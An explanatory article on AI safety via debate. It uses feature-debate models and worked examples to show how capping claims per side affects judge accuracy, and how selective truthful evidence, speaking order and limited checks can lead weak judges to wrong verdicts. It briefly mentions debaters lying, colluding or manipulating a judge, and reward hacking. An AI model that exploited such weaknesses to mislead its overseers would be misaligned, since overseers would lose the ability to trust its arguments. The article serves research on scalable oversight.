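# Limits on argument complexity in debate: how capping the number of claims affects judge accuracy

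## What a debate is and what can be capped

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks its work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly.

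In this game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "pick the one who said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum because whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

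Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. They never mention most of the relevant considerations, such as Bali's beaches, the Alaskan summer or the option of Hawaii. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply through a larger tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, the way that line ends is evidence about the whole tree.

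Because the debaters' rewards are opposed, each gains by exposing the other's lies. Rewarding both whenever both seem honest would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and the two could then settle on lies that agree with each other. Debate therefore depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) states this assumption outright and treats it as an empirical matter, but apart from one small experiment with images of handwritten digits, it leaves the testing to others.

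Debate puts a weak judge over strong systems mostly because no stronger judge may be available. Developers already train models on human ratings of their answers, and if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. It applies to machine judges too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. The assumption behind debate is that judging an argument takes less ability than producing one. For example, a novice at the board game Go cannot assess a champion's move, but can count the score after a second champion has played the game out against the first.

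### What a format can limit

A debate format can limit at least five things that people lump together as the debate's length, and these can vary independently.

One thing that can be capped is the number of claims per side. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which every claim truthfully reveals one fact about the world, each debater may make N claims, and the judge has "patience" for only the resulting 2N. The model does not represent words, so each claim counts as one toward the limit however long a person would need to explain it.

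A limit on turns governs something else, the chance to reply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns. They also held each turn to 100 words, to keep their human judges attentive, and a word limit of that kind governs how complicated a single point can be. (Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques during training.)

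A debate can also cap evidence, meaning material the judge can trust without trusting the debater. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a short story that the judge had not read. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation, so a round could expose up to about 1.8% of an average story. Irving and colleagues set a much tighter limit in an informal game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate but can talk as much as the format allows. By their account, the pixel limit mattered little. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel to expose her, so if he chooses not to, he has in effect conceded that she is right. The amount of talk and the judge's ability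 to follow it did constrain the game.

The last quantity that can be capped is the judge's own work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and transcript that the judge has to read, and places no limit on the transcript's length. In its cross-examination format, one debater writes out an entire calculation, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. This makes the transcript far longer but the judge's share of it far smaller, which is worthwhile if human time is the main constraint. Kovařík and Carey also allow their judge one check per debate. They leave lies out of their model because, with this check, a debater gains nothing from a false statement that the opponent can point out and the judge can then test and penalise.

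Two debate formats of equal length can limit different things. For example, Nora and Sam disagree about whether the family should buy a certain used car, and their mother will decide after reading 600 words. In one format, each writes a single 300-word letter without seeing the other's. In the other, they alternate, with six turns each of 50 words. In his letter, Sam can list ten faults at 30 words each, and Nora cannot answer any of them. In the short turns, when he says that the gearbox slips and she replies that a garage replaced it in March, he has to address her reply or drop the point. But the short turns also make it harder for Nora to present a long argument. If her best argument is a 120-word explanation of why the engine should last despite its mileage, she must split it over three turns, with Sam interrupting. Neither format determines whether their mother may phone the garage,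 which might help her more than reading the debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy, a baseline in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. To make the comparison fair, they limited every transcript to 900 words over three rounds, giving each of the two debaters 150 words a turn and the lone consultant 300. The judge read the same amount of text from the experts either way, but the consultant had twice as much room to develop each point and no informed opponent to attack it.

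### Showing everything, or choosing what to show

With no cap at all, the problem that debate addresses would in one sense disappear. Michael and colleagues point out that if their debates could run on indefinitely, the debaters could quote the entire story and the judge would know as much as they did. The judge would also have had to read the entire story. They wanted to know what debate could do within a non-expert's limited time and attention, so they charged judges for length. A judge who ended the debate with probability *p* on the correct answer, after choosing *t* times to continue, scored

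log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Moving from 70% to 90% confidence in the right answer raises the first term by about 0.36, which is more than the penalty for seven further rounds but less than the penalty for eight. A judge who expects a smaller gain from seven more rounds should stop earlier.

Even when everything is disclosed, a reader may have no trustworthy way to judge the record, which can be far longer than a short story. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the AI agents involved had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the small team used AI models to read the transcripts, spent roughly $400,000 doing so, and still could not be sure that those models had reported the contents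 accurately.

A debate can be hard to judge because of the judge's limited memory as well as the debate's length. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can remember only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this judge can still decide correctly, just as an amateur can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and then counting the final score. They suspect that real people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

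When a format caps the number of claims, debaters must choose which ones the judge sees. This choice matters even when nobody lies. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine the arguments that lead to it. A debater still decides which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The paper is concerned with what else a judge may absorb while reaching the right answer. Under a tight cap, these decisions can also affect the verdict, because a debater may leave out claims that would have changed it.

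A cap can also protect the judge. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence could manipulate a person into doing something dangerous, so a manipulator limited to short statements would need many of them, giving the opponent time to warn the judge. Khan and colleagues set strict word limits partly because language-model judges tend to favour whichever side writes more.

A capped debate can also end well if the debaters show that the question can't be settled within the cap. Suppose they disagree about who wins a certain board game, and the format allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will run too long to settle. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within the limit; otherwise, she has shown that the answer lies beyond the cap. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an admission of ignorance defended in this way.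 They also see a risk that pleading ignorance will always be the best strategy, in which case the debate would decide nothing.

### Prior belief, updating and equilibrium

Theoretical work on caps uses the idea of a judge's prior belief, which is the probability the judge gives each answer before hearing any argument. Michael and colleagues asked judges for this probability at the start of every debate. The debates were about fictional stories, and hardly anyone could guess the answers, so judges began between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

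Bayesian updating is the rule for revising that probability as facts arrive. It is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the fact is if the answer is true ÷ how likely it is if the answer is false).

Say Nora and Sam's mother starts at even odds that the car is sound. Nora shows that it passed an inspection. If sound cars pass nine times in ten and faulty ones three times in ten, the fact is three times likelier for a sound car, and the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Sam then points to a patch of rust that is twice as common on faulty cars. The odds fall to 3 to 2, or 60%. (Multiplying in this way assumes that rust and inspection results are unrelated among cars in the same condition.)

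The calculation doesn't account for Sam having looked for the worst thing he could find and found nothing worse than rust. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model makes the same mistake. It starts from an accurate prior and updates correctly on every fact revealed, but treats the facts as though nobody had selected them.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-statement version of the holiday debate, Alice names a place, Bob names another, and the judge can tell which is better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name the best one and win, so her only safe opening is the true answer. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. "Optimal play" means play at equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting when optimal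 play always ends in the correct answer, whatever the state of the world. They also define a weaker standard that only requires the error to be small on average.

### Judge accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the true answer. It differs from a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks that debater's answer. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, while measuring a win rate does not. The questions for which people most want debate have no answer key, so experimenters test debate on questions whose answers they already know. Khan and colleagues measure accuracy on debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side wins by being the better debater.

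Judges' accuracy after a debate means little without knowing their accuracy beforehand. Carro and colleagues recorded what people believed about little-known technologies before they read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and arranged for roughly half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The final figure is only slightly better than a coin toss, but it is a substantial improvement on where the judges started. Consultancy produced no improvement, and weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

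Figures like these describe the particular debaters tested, while theorems describe optimal play. One such theorem, from 2018, shows that debate can in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class of computational problems. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally and that behaviour near the optimum is what matters, but they can only hope, not prove, that such behaviour will be good enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to conclude from such theorems that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues for making learning central to oversight research.

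A proof that N claims are enough means that the honest side has a way to win with N claims, but a particular debater may not find it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy when the debaters were human, many of them from a university debating team. When GPT-4 argued instead, the two formats did not differ. Even among the humans, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. More space would have helped an honest debater who ran out of it, but not one who never noticed the decisive passage.

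## When the cap is smaller than the number of facts that matter

An honest debater who can show only some of the relevant facts may lose to an opponent who has no useful facts. How badly the debate goes wrong depends on how the facts combine. Kovařík and Carey derived both results in feature debate, their model of truthful claims.

### The rules of a feature debate

The model represents the world as an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A feature that can only be 0 or 1 is a yes-or-no fact. The idea comes from an experiment in which Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a third program that could not see the image. There, the image is the world and each pixel is a feature.

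A question is a function *f* that turns the list into a single number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, the true answer is 1 or 0. A question usually depends on only a few features in the list, so a debater with nothing useful to say can cite irrelevant ones.

The debate runs as follows.

1. A world comes up at random. Both debaters see all of it. The judge knows only how probable each possible world was.
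2. Each debater states an answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
3. A coin toss decides who speaks first. The debaters then alternate, each revealing the true value of one feature that is not yet out, until both have made N claims.
4. The judge takes all the worlds that fit the 2N revealed facts and averages *f* over them, weighting each world by its probability. For a yes-or-no question, this average is the judge's probability that the answer is yes.
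5. The answer closer to the judge's figure wins. Debater 1's payoff is

|judge's figure − answer 2| − |judge's figure − answer 1|,

and debater 2's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed.

The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. The average in step 4 does not correct for the debaters having selected the facts.

After both debaters have given their answers, the one with the higher answer tries to push the judge's figure up and the other tries to push it down. If both play well, the figure ends at L when the debater pushing down speaks last, and at H when the debater pushing up speaks last. L is never above H, because speaking last never hurts a debater. The judge's figure depends on which facts have been revealed and not on their order, so a debater who speaks second can follow the plan it would have used as first speaker, one turn later.

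When the debaters choose their answers they don't yet know the order, so each faces L or H with equal probability. The average distance from an answer *a* to the judge's figure is therefore

½(|*a* − L| + |*a* − H|).

This is the same for every *a* between L and H and grows as *a* moves outside them. The best answers are therefore exactly those from L to H, and the worst error under optimal play is the distance from the truth to the farther of L and H. (An intermediate formula in Kovařík and Carey's appendix misstates the payoffs for some answers outside this range, but their conclusion is the same.) If the format fixes the speaking order in advance instead of using a coin toss, the debater who speaks second does best by choosing at random between L and H, the most extreme answers it can defend.

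### Enough claims

Proposition 9 of the paper states that if the answer depends on at most N features, truth wins. Either debater can reveal every relevant feature within its own N claims, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent reveals one of those features, the debater needs one fewer claim. Once all of them are revealed, every world that the judge still considers possible has the same, true value of *f*. So a debater pushing the figure down can always get it at least as low as the truth, and a debater pushing it up can always get it at least as high. L and H therefore both equal the truth, which is the only optimal answer.

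The proof doesn't use the judge's prior belief. A judge with badly mistaken expectations still reaches the right answer, and so does one who ignores selection, because the revealed facts leave nothing to guess. But the judge must be able to work out *f* from those facts, which may be the hard part with a real question.

N can also be smaller than the proposition suggests. Say a committee of seven has voted on a motion that needs four votes to pass. The result depends on all seven votes, but a debater can prove that the motion passed by showing four votes in favour. Complexity theorists call such a set of facts a certificate. *Certificate Complexity of Elementary Symmetric Boolean Functions of Arbitrary Degree* (Zhang and Li, 2026) defines a certificate as a set of inputs whose actual values force the function's value, whatever the other inputs are. The proof of Proposition 9 also works for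 a yes-or-no question if the honest debater can show a certificate in N claims.

If the judge considers every combination of facts possible, the critical debate length is the size of the smallest certificate in the actual world. With fewer claims per side than this, the correct answer is no longer guaranteed to win. If the committee split four to three and each side has only three claims, the debaters show three votes each way, and a judge who thinks of each vote as a coin flip gives each outcome a probability of ½. If a debater can stall by making claims that take several others to answer, the certificate has to include those answers, which makes it larger.

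Zhang and Li calculate the worst-case certificate size for a family of functions. The seven-member majority vote belongs to this family and needs four facts. The family also includes the conjunction, which is true only if all its inputs are, and the exclusive-or, which is true if an odd number of its inputs are. Both need every input in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey use these two functions to show what happens when the cap is one claim too low. In Proposition 10, they state that if the answer depends on N+1 features, the error can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world and ½ on average over all worlds.

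### When every fact has to hold

Nora tells her mother that the used car will pass its annual inspection. It will pass only if five components are all sound, and they are. Her mother gives each component an independent 50% chance of being sound, so she starts with a probability of 1/32 that the car will pass. Nora and her sibling Sam may each make two claims.

Nora shows that the brakes are sound, then that the steering is sound. Each fact doubles the probability, first to 1/16 and then to 1/8. Sam has no faulty component to show, so he talks about the upholstery and the radio. Everything he says is true, but none of it affects the inspection, so his mother's estimate stays at 1/8 when the correct probability is 1.

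With K facts that must all hold and N claims per side, the judge ends at

2^−(K−N).

Speaking order makes no difference, so L and H are both 1/8 and each debater's best answer is 1/8. The error is 7/8. If the format allowed only yes or no, their mother would say no. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs more claims than the other to prove its case. If one component had been faulty, Sam could have proved his case with a single claim, while Nora needs five to prove hers.

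This example does not reach the error of 1 in Proposition 10. If the cap is one claim short, the judge with coin-flip facts ends at ½, so the error is ½. The main text of the paper presents the coin-flip version as proof of the worst case, but the appendix uses a different construction. Each feature can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the question is whether the first N+1 features are all exactly 1. Because a feature has zero chance of being exactly 1, the judge gives "yes" zero probability until it has seen all N+1 features, and one debater can show only N. The judge therefore ends at 0 when the truth is 1, which gives an error of 1.

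The construction is valid, but it relies on a world to which the judge gave probability zero. Ordinary yes-or-no facts can produce nearly the same error without such a world. Suppose the judge thinks each of K facts holds independently with probability *p*. If all K hold and the judge sees all but one, it assigns probability *p* to their all holding, so its error is 1 − *p*, which approaches 1 as *p* shrinks. But the judge's initial probability that all K facts hold is *p*ᴷ, so errors near 1 happen only in worlds it thought nearly impossible.

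The judge's average error on the conjunction is much smaller than the worst-case error. With five coin-flip components and two claims per debater, all five components are sound one time in 32, and the error is then 7/8. The other 31 times, Sam shows a faulty component and the judge correctly concludes that the car will fail. The average error is therefore 7/256, or about 0.03, compared with about 0.06 if the debaters could make no claims. The debate more than halves the average error, but it helps very little in the one case where Nora is right.

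### When the last fact can reverse the answer

The average error is large only if the question is hard in every world. An example is whether a hallway light is on when it has five switches, each of which reverses it, so that the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. Someone who knows the positions of four switches, but thinks the fifth is equally likely to be up or down, has no information about whether the light is on.

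This judge stays at ½ until all five positions have been revealed. Each side needs five claims, because the debater whose answer is wrong has no reason to help. It can spend its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the wallpaper, so the honest debater has to reveal all five positions alone. With fewer than five claims per side, both debaters do best to answer ½. The true answer is always 0 or 1, so the error is ½ in every world and on average. This is the other half of Proposition 10, and the construction in the appendix doesn't rely on an improbable world.

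The figures below are for five coin-flip facts, all true. Five is odd, so the right answer to both questions is 1.

| Claims per side | Judge's probability that all five hold | Judge's probability that an odd number hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the judge must answer yes or no about the light, its accuracy is 50% at every cap from zero to four and 100% at five. An experimenter who raised the cap from one claim to four would see no improvement and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that longer debates don't help.

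Whether ½ should count as a failure is debatable. It does by Kovařík and Carey's measure, which is the distance between the final answer and the truth. But the judge began and ended at ½, so the debate neither helped nor misled it. A person who acts only on confident verdicts would lose little. The conjunction seems more dangerous in practice. Although the debate moved Nora's mother in the right direction, she finishes seven-eighths sure that the car will fail, and she may well act on that belief.

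The exclusive-or can also produce confident errors if the judge's expectations are lopsided. Suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 5% chance of being up, and all five are up. Before any claims, it gives a 20% chance that the light is on. Each time a raised switch is revealed, the judge still expects the remaining switches to be down, so its estimate moves to 83% after the first, 14% after the second, 91% after the third and 5% after the fourth. After four claims, the judge is 95% sure that the light is off, although it is on.

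With two claims per side, the last speaker brings the judge most of the way to its side. The judge's final probability that the light is on is 83% if the last speaker argues that it is on, and 14% if the last speaker argues that it is off. As the expected chance of a raised switch falls towards zero, these probabilities approach 100% and 0%.

The judge puts the chance of all five switches being up at about one in three million, so a judge who is right about that will hardly ever be in this situation. Kovařík and Carey point out, however, that the same behaviour might become normal with a biased judge. If raised switches are common but the judge believes they are rare, the swings will happen all the time.

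### Reversing the speaking order

Swings like these suggest a way to detect a bad debate without knowing the answer, which is to run it twice and reverse the speaking order the second time. Kovařík and Carey state in Corollary 11 that when both debaters give optimal answers, the one who argues last gains exactly the distance between the two answers. That advantage can be as large as the gap between L and H.

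If the gap between L and H is δ, the truth must be at least δ/2 from one of them. The worst error under optimal play is therefore at least δ/2, and it equals δ/2 only if the truth is exactly halfway between L and H. In the hallway light example, δ is 0.69, so the worst error must be at least 0.35, and the actual error is 0.86.

A small gap, however, does not show that the error is small. In the example of Nora's mother, the final estimate is 1/8 whoever speaks last, so δ is zero while the error is 7/8. With coin-flip switches, δ is again zero and the error is ½. Both questions behind Proposition 10 would also pass the test. The test detects debates in which the outcome depends on who speaks last, but it misses those in which the cap leaves the honest side too few claims to make its case.

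The pixel experiment shows the same pattern in practice. Irving and colleagues capped the debate at four or six pixels, so each side revealed two or three. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was a classifier that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. In one version the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and in the other it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

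| Format | Honest side wins, speaking first | Honest side wins, speaking second | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar free to adapt | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17 points | 40% |
| 6 pixels, liar free to adapt | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14 points | 26% |
| 4 pixels, liar commits | 83.8% | 86.7% | 3 points | 15% |
| 6 pixels, liar commits | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3 points | 11% |

The bound also applies to win rates, because two different verdicts on the same image cannot both be right. Large gaps went with large errors, but the bound was loose every time. In the last row, the bound is half the gap, or 1.5 points, while the judge was wrong on 11% of images. Requiring the liar to commit reduced the error more than the two extra pixels did.

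People may favour the first speaker instead. Kovařík and Carey suggest in a footnote that an opening statement can anchor a judge or frame the question. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories. Two language models accused different suspects, and each gave three speeches. Readers picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 who read debates without deliberately manipulative rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%.

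This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. Among readers who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest. Story difficulty could therefore explain some or all of the difference between the two speaking orders. The last-mover test avoids this problem only if it uses the same question in both orders.

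*When Order Matters* (2026) varied the speaking order in discussions among language models that settled on a majority answer without a judge. A strong model had more influence when it spoke before two weaker ones than when it spoke after them, and the group's answers were also more accurate. Feature debate cannot produce this kind of advantage, because its judge reaches the same belief from the same facts in any order. The order matters only if it changes what the debaters choose to reveal. If real judges favour whoever spoke first, they are probably weighting the same content differently depending on when it came, and a higher cap on claims wouldn't obviously fix that.

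### What the results assume

Proposition 9 depends on the judge believing every fact. The judge's single check is meant to deter lies, but checks can also lead to more wins for the dishonest side. In a small informal experiment, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of a language model debated questions about invented countries, and each question took several facts to answer. The judge, also a language model, could have another model check whether the source text supported a statement. With the stronger of two judges, the dishonest side won 1.9% of debates without checks, 8.8% with one check, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With the weaker judge, it won 18.6% without checks and between 21% and 26% with them.

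About 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes happened because the checking model wrongly rejected a true or nearly true claim from the honest side. In one case, the text reported that a penalty had been paid and didn't mention any dispute. The checking model was asked whether the text stated that payment was made "without dispute", and it answered no.

About 80% of the weaker judge's new mistakes are more relevant to the conjunction example. In these, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, learned that it was true, and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. In feature debate, Sam's remarks about the upholstery have no effect on his mother, but with a judge like this one they would help him, and Nora would end up below 1/8. The experiment used only 106 questions and fairly weak models, so the exact rates matter less than the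 kinds of mistake.

Both debaters in the model also know every fact and which ones matter. Human debaters don't. In the short-story debates run by Michael and colleagues, the honest side had often overlooked an important piece of evidence. An honest debater who spends claims on the wrong facts needs a cap above the critical length. But a dishonest debater who doesn't know which switches control the light might help the honest side by revealing one of them by accident.

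Proposition 10 depends heavily on the ban on high-level claims. A debater in a feature debate cannot claim that "an odd number of the first three switches are up" and challenge the opponent to dispute it. Kovařík and Carey expect that such claims would often let debaters settle a question in less time, and say the claims seem critical to whether debate works at all. The two constructions show how a cap affects debaters who can only present evidence.

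In some real debates, the debaters' replies to each other may do little to help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared ordinary debate with a format in which two models argued for opposing answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge, another model, was nearly as accurate in this format as in ordinary debate. Either the debaters were not effectively refuting each other or the judge gained little when they did. More capable models may make better use of their replies.

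The conjunction result also assumes that the judge ignores how a debater chooses which facts to show. Sam would have shown his mother a faulty component if there had been one, so she can infer from his choice of the upholstery that there was none. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges who commit in advance to a rule that takes such choices into account.

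Finally, both constructions use questions in which the facts matter only in combination. A judge who knows four of the five switch positions is no closer to the answer, and a judge who knows that four of the five components are sound still faces even odds on the inspection's outcome. A cap reduces accuracy much less when each fact is useful evidence on its own.

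## When each claim adds a little evidence

When a family decides whether to buy a used car, few facts settle the question on their own. A full service history counts in the car's favour, an oil leak counts against it, and the family weighs the two. Kovařík and Carey model questions like this as feature debates, in which the facts are independent evidence. They say this is a reasonable approximation for choosing a car. The model fits questionnaire answers from people who don't know each other even better.

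Facts are independent in this sense if learning one would not help someone who already knows the answer predict the others. Among sound cars, those with good tyres are no more likely than the rest to have a clean interior, and the same is true among faulty cars. If the facts are not independent, a judge may count the same evidence twice, for instance by treating two newspaper stories from one witness as though they came from two witnesses.

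### Why evidence adds up

Bayesian updating multiplies the odds by a number for each new fact. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the sums are easier in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, +1 means about 73% and +3 about 95%. Negative values are the mirror image, so −3 means about 5%. Each fact shifts the judge's log-odds by

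ln(how likely the fact is if the answer is yes ÷ how likely it is if the answer is no).

The size of this shift is the fact's strength. In the earlier example, the inspection result tripled the odds that the car was sound, a shift of +1.10, and the rust halved them, a shift of −0.69. Starting from even odds, the shifts add up to +0.41, which gives a 60% probability that the car is sound, as before.

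The debate is now about how likely the answer is to be yes, given every fact in the world, so the correct answer is a probability. If the complete record makes a car 73% likely to be sound, then 73% is correct even if the car breaks down the next day.

Every fact supports yes, supports no or is irrelevant. Each debater uses the facts on its own side and turns to irrelevant ones when those run out. A fact shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever else the judge has heard. A debater therefore gains nothing by saving a fact for later and can't weaken the opponent's facts, so its best N claims are its N strongest. Their order doesn't affect the judge's final log-odds, but a debater who thinks the judge might stop early should begin with the strongest.

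Corollary 12 of the paper follows directly. With N claims per side, the judge's final log-odds are

prior log-odds + the N strongest facts for yes − the N strongest facts for no,

and the only equilibrium is for both debaters to answer with the matching probability. Speaking last brings no advantage, so L and H are equal. The wild swings of the hallway-light example cannot happen here, but reversing the speaking order also can't reveal a mistake.

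The size of the mistake is

correct log-odds − judge's log-odds = unused evidence for yes − unused evidence for no,

where a side's unused evidence is the total strength of the facts it had no room to present. A cap does no damage if both sides leave out equal amounts. (Kovařík and Carey assume that no single fact is infinitely strong and that at most one side has an infinite total.)

### How a tight cap can reverse the verdict

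The following example is invented, not taken from Kovařík and Carey. Nora has ten small signs that the used car is sound. Each has strength 0.5, which means it is about 1.6 times as common among sound cars as among faulty ones. Sam has two signs that the car is faulty. Each has strength 2, which means it is about 7.4 times as common among faulty cars as among sound ones. Their mother starts at even odds. Nora's signs add up to 5 and Sam's to 4, so the total is +1 in favor of the car being sound, and the correct answer is that it is 73% likely to be sound.

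If each may make only two claims, Nora presents evidence worth 1 and Sam presents evidence worth 4. Their mother ends at −3, or about 5%. The whole error comes from the evidence worth 4 that Nora had to leave out, since Sam left out nothing.

| Claims per side | Nora's evidence | Sam's evidence | Final log-odds | Probability that the car is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 18% |
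| 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 73% |

Raising the cap from one claim to two makes their mother's answer worse. After that, each extra claim helps only Nora, but she needs nine in total before her mother leans the right way. A tight cap favours the side with a few strong points, whether or not that side is right. If Nora had only six small signs, the full evidence would add up to −1 and Sam would deserve to win. A cap of two would still leave their mother at 5%, which is overconfident but on the correct side.

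Cutting a debater's weakest facts does little harm when strength falls off quickly. If each fact is half as strong as the one before, all the facts beyond the cap add up to no more than the last one presented. If that last fact had a strength of 0.1 in log-odds, the missing ones could move a judge at 50% by only about 2.5 percentage points. The cut also doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict if the missing evidence favours the side already ahead, or is too weak to move the judge across 50%. The effect on the judge's probability depends on where the judge starts, since a shift of 4 in log-odds changes it by 68 points when moving from −3 to +1, but by less than one point when moving from +5 to +9.

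But Nora's ten signs are probably not independent. One careful owner would explain the service stamps, the matching tyres and the clean interior. Then her signs are worth less than 5 together, and the cap weakens her case by less than the table shows. Weak points in a long list often overlap in this way. The cap does the most damage when they come from separate sources, such as ten witnesses who have never met.

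Sam also benefits from being able to make irrelevant claims that don't hurt his case. Kovařík and Carey note that a debater who runs out of other facts may have to reveal evidence against its own case. If the format allowed only the twelve relevant facts and no passing, Sam would have to start presenting Nora's signs on his third turn, and their mother would hear all twelve facts after six claims per side. A rule against irrelevant claims could therefore provide some of the benefit of a higher cap, if somebody could enforce it.

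A case built from many weak points creates another problem for debate. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by refuting any one of the opponent's points, because this lets a short exchange settle a large argument. But refuting one of Nora's signs removes only a tenth of her case. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Sam could attack a weak sign only if Nora had overstated her confidence in it. They want experiments before anyone relies on this, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Even if it protected the signs Nora presents, she would still have to leave out any that didn't fit under the cap.

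### Stopping before the cap

If both debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can sometimes tell who will win before the debate ends. A debater whose latest claim had strength *s* has nothing stronger left, so *r* more rounds can add at most *r* × *s* to that side. Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge can stop once the losing debater can no longer move the judge's estimate past the midpoint between the two answers.

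Suppose Nora answers a flat yes, Sam a flat no, and the cap is seven. After two rounds their mother is at −3, and Nora's last sign was worth 0.5. Five more rounds can add at most 2.5 for Nora, so their mother can stop, which saves five rounds and leads to the same wrong verdict as hearing all seven. With a cap of ten, eight more rounds could add 4, so she has to keep listening. Stopping once the trailing debater can't catch up also gives debaters a reason to start with their strongest facts, because a losing debater who holds one back may never get to use it.

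Kovařík and Carey also give a limit on how far the judge can be from the truth. If the answer depends on at most K facts, they put the greatest possible distance in log-odds at

(the larger of the two debaters' last strengths) × (K − 2N).

The formula assumes that all 2N claims were relevant. With four claims each in the car example, K is 12, Nora's last claim had strength 0.5 and Sam's had strength 0, so the formula gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. But their mother is at −2 and the truth is +1, so the actual distance is 3. Subtracting from K only the six relevant facts she has heard corrects this, giving 0.5 × 6 = 3.

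With this correction, the limit becomes much tighter once Sam runs out of strong claims. After two rounds, his last claim has strength 2 and eight relevant facts remain, so the truth could be as far as 16 from their mother's estimate. In the third round he says something irrelevant, which means no remaining fact can be stronger than 0.5, and the seven that remain can add up to at most 3.5. Their mother's estimate is −2.5, so the truth is somewhere between −6 and +1, and she can't yet rule out that Nora is right.

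### Facts that take several claims to state

Some facts are too detailed for a single claim. From one claim, a judge might learn which city a person lives in, for example, but not the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each feature as a binary number and letting each claim reveal the feature's next digit. The first digit shows whether the feature lies in the lower or upper half of its range, and each further digit halves the remaining range.

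They then assume that later features matter progressively less. Changing the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, changing the second by at most L/4, and so on, where L is the most the answer can vary in total. Under this assumption, Proposition 13 states that with N claims per side the error is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down.

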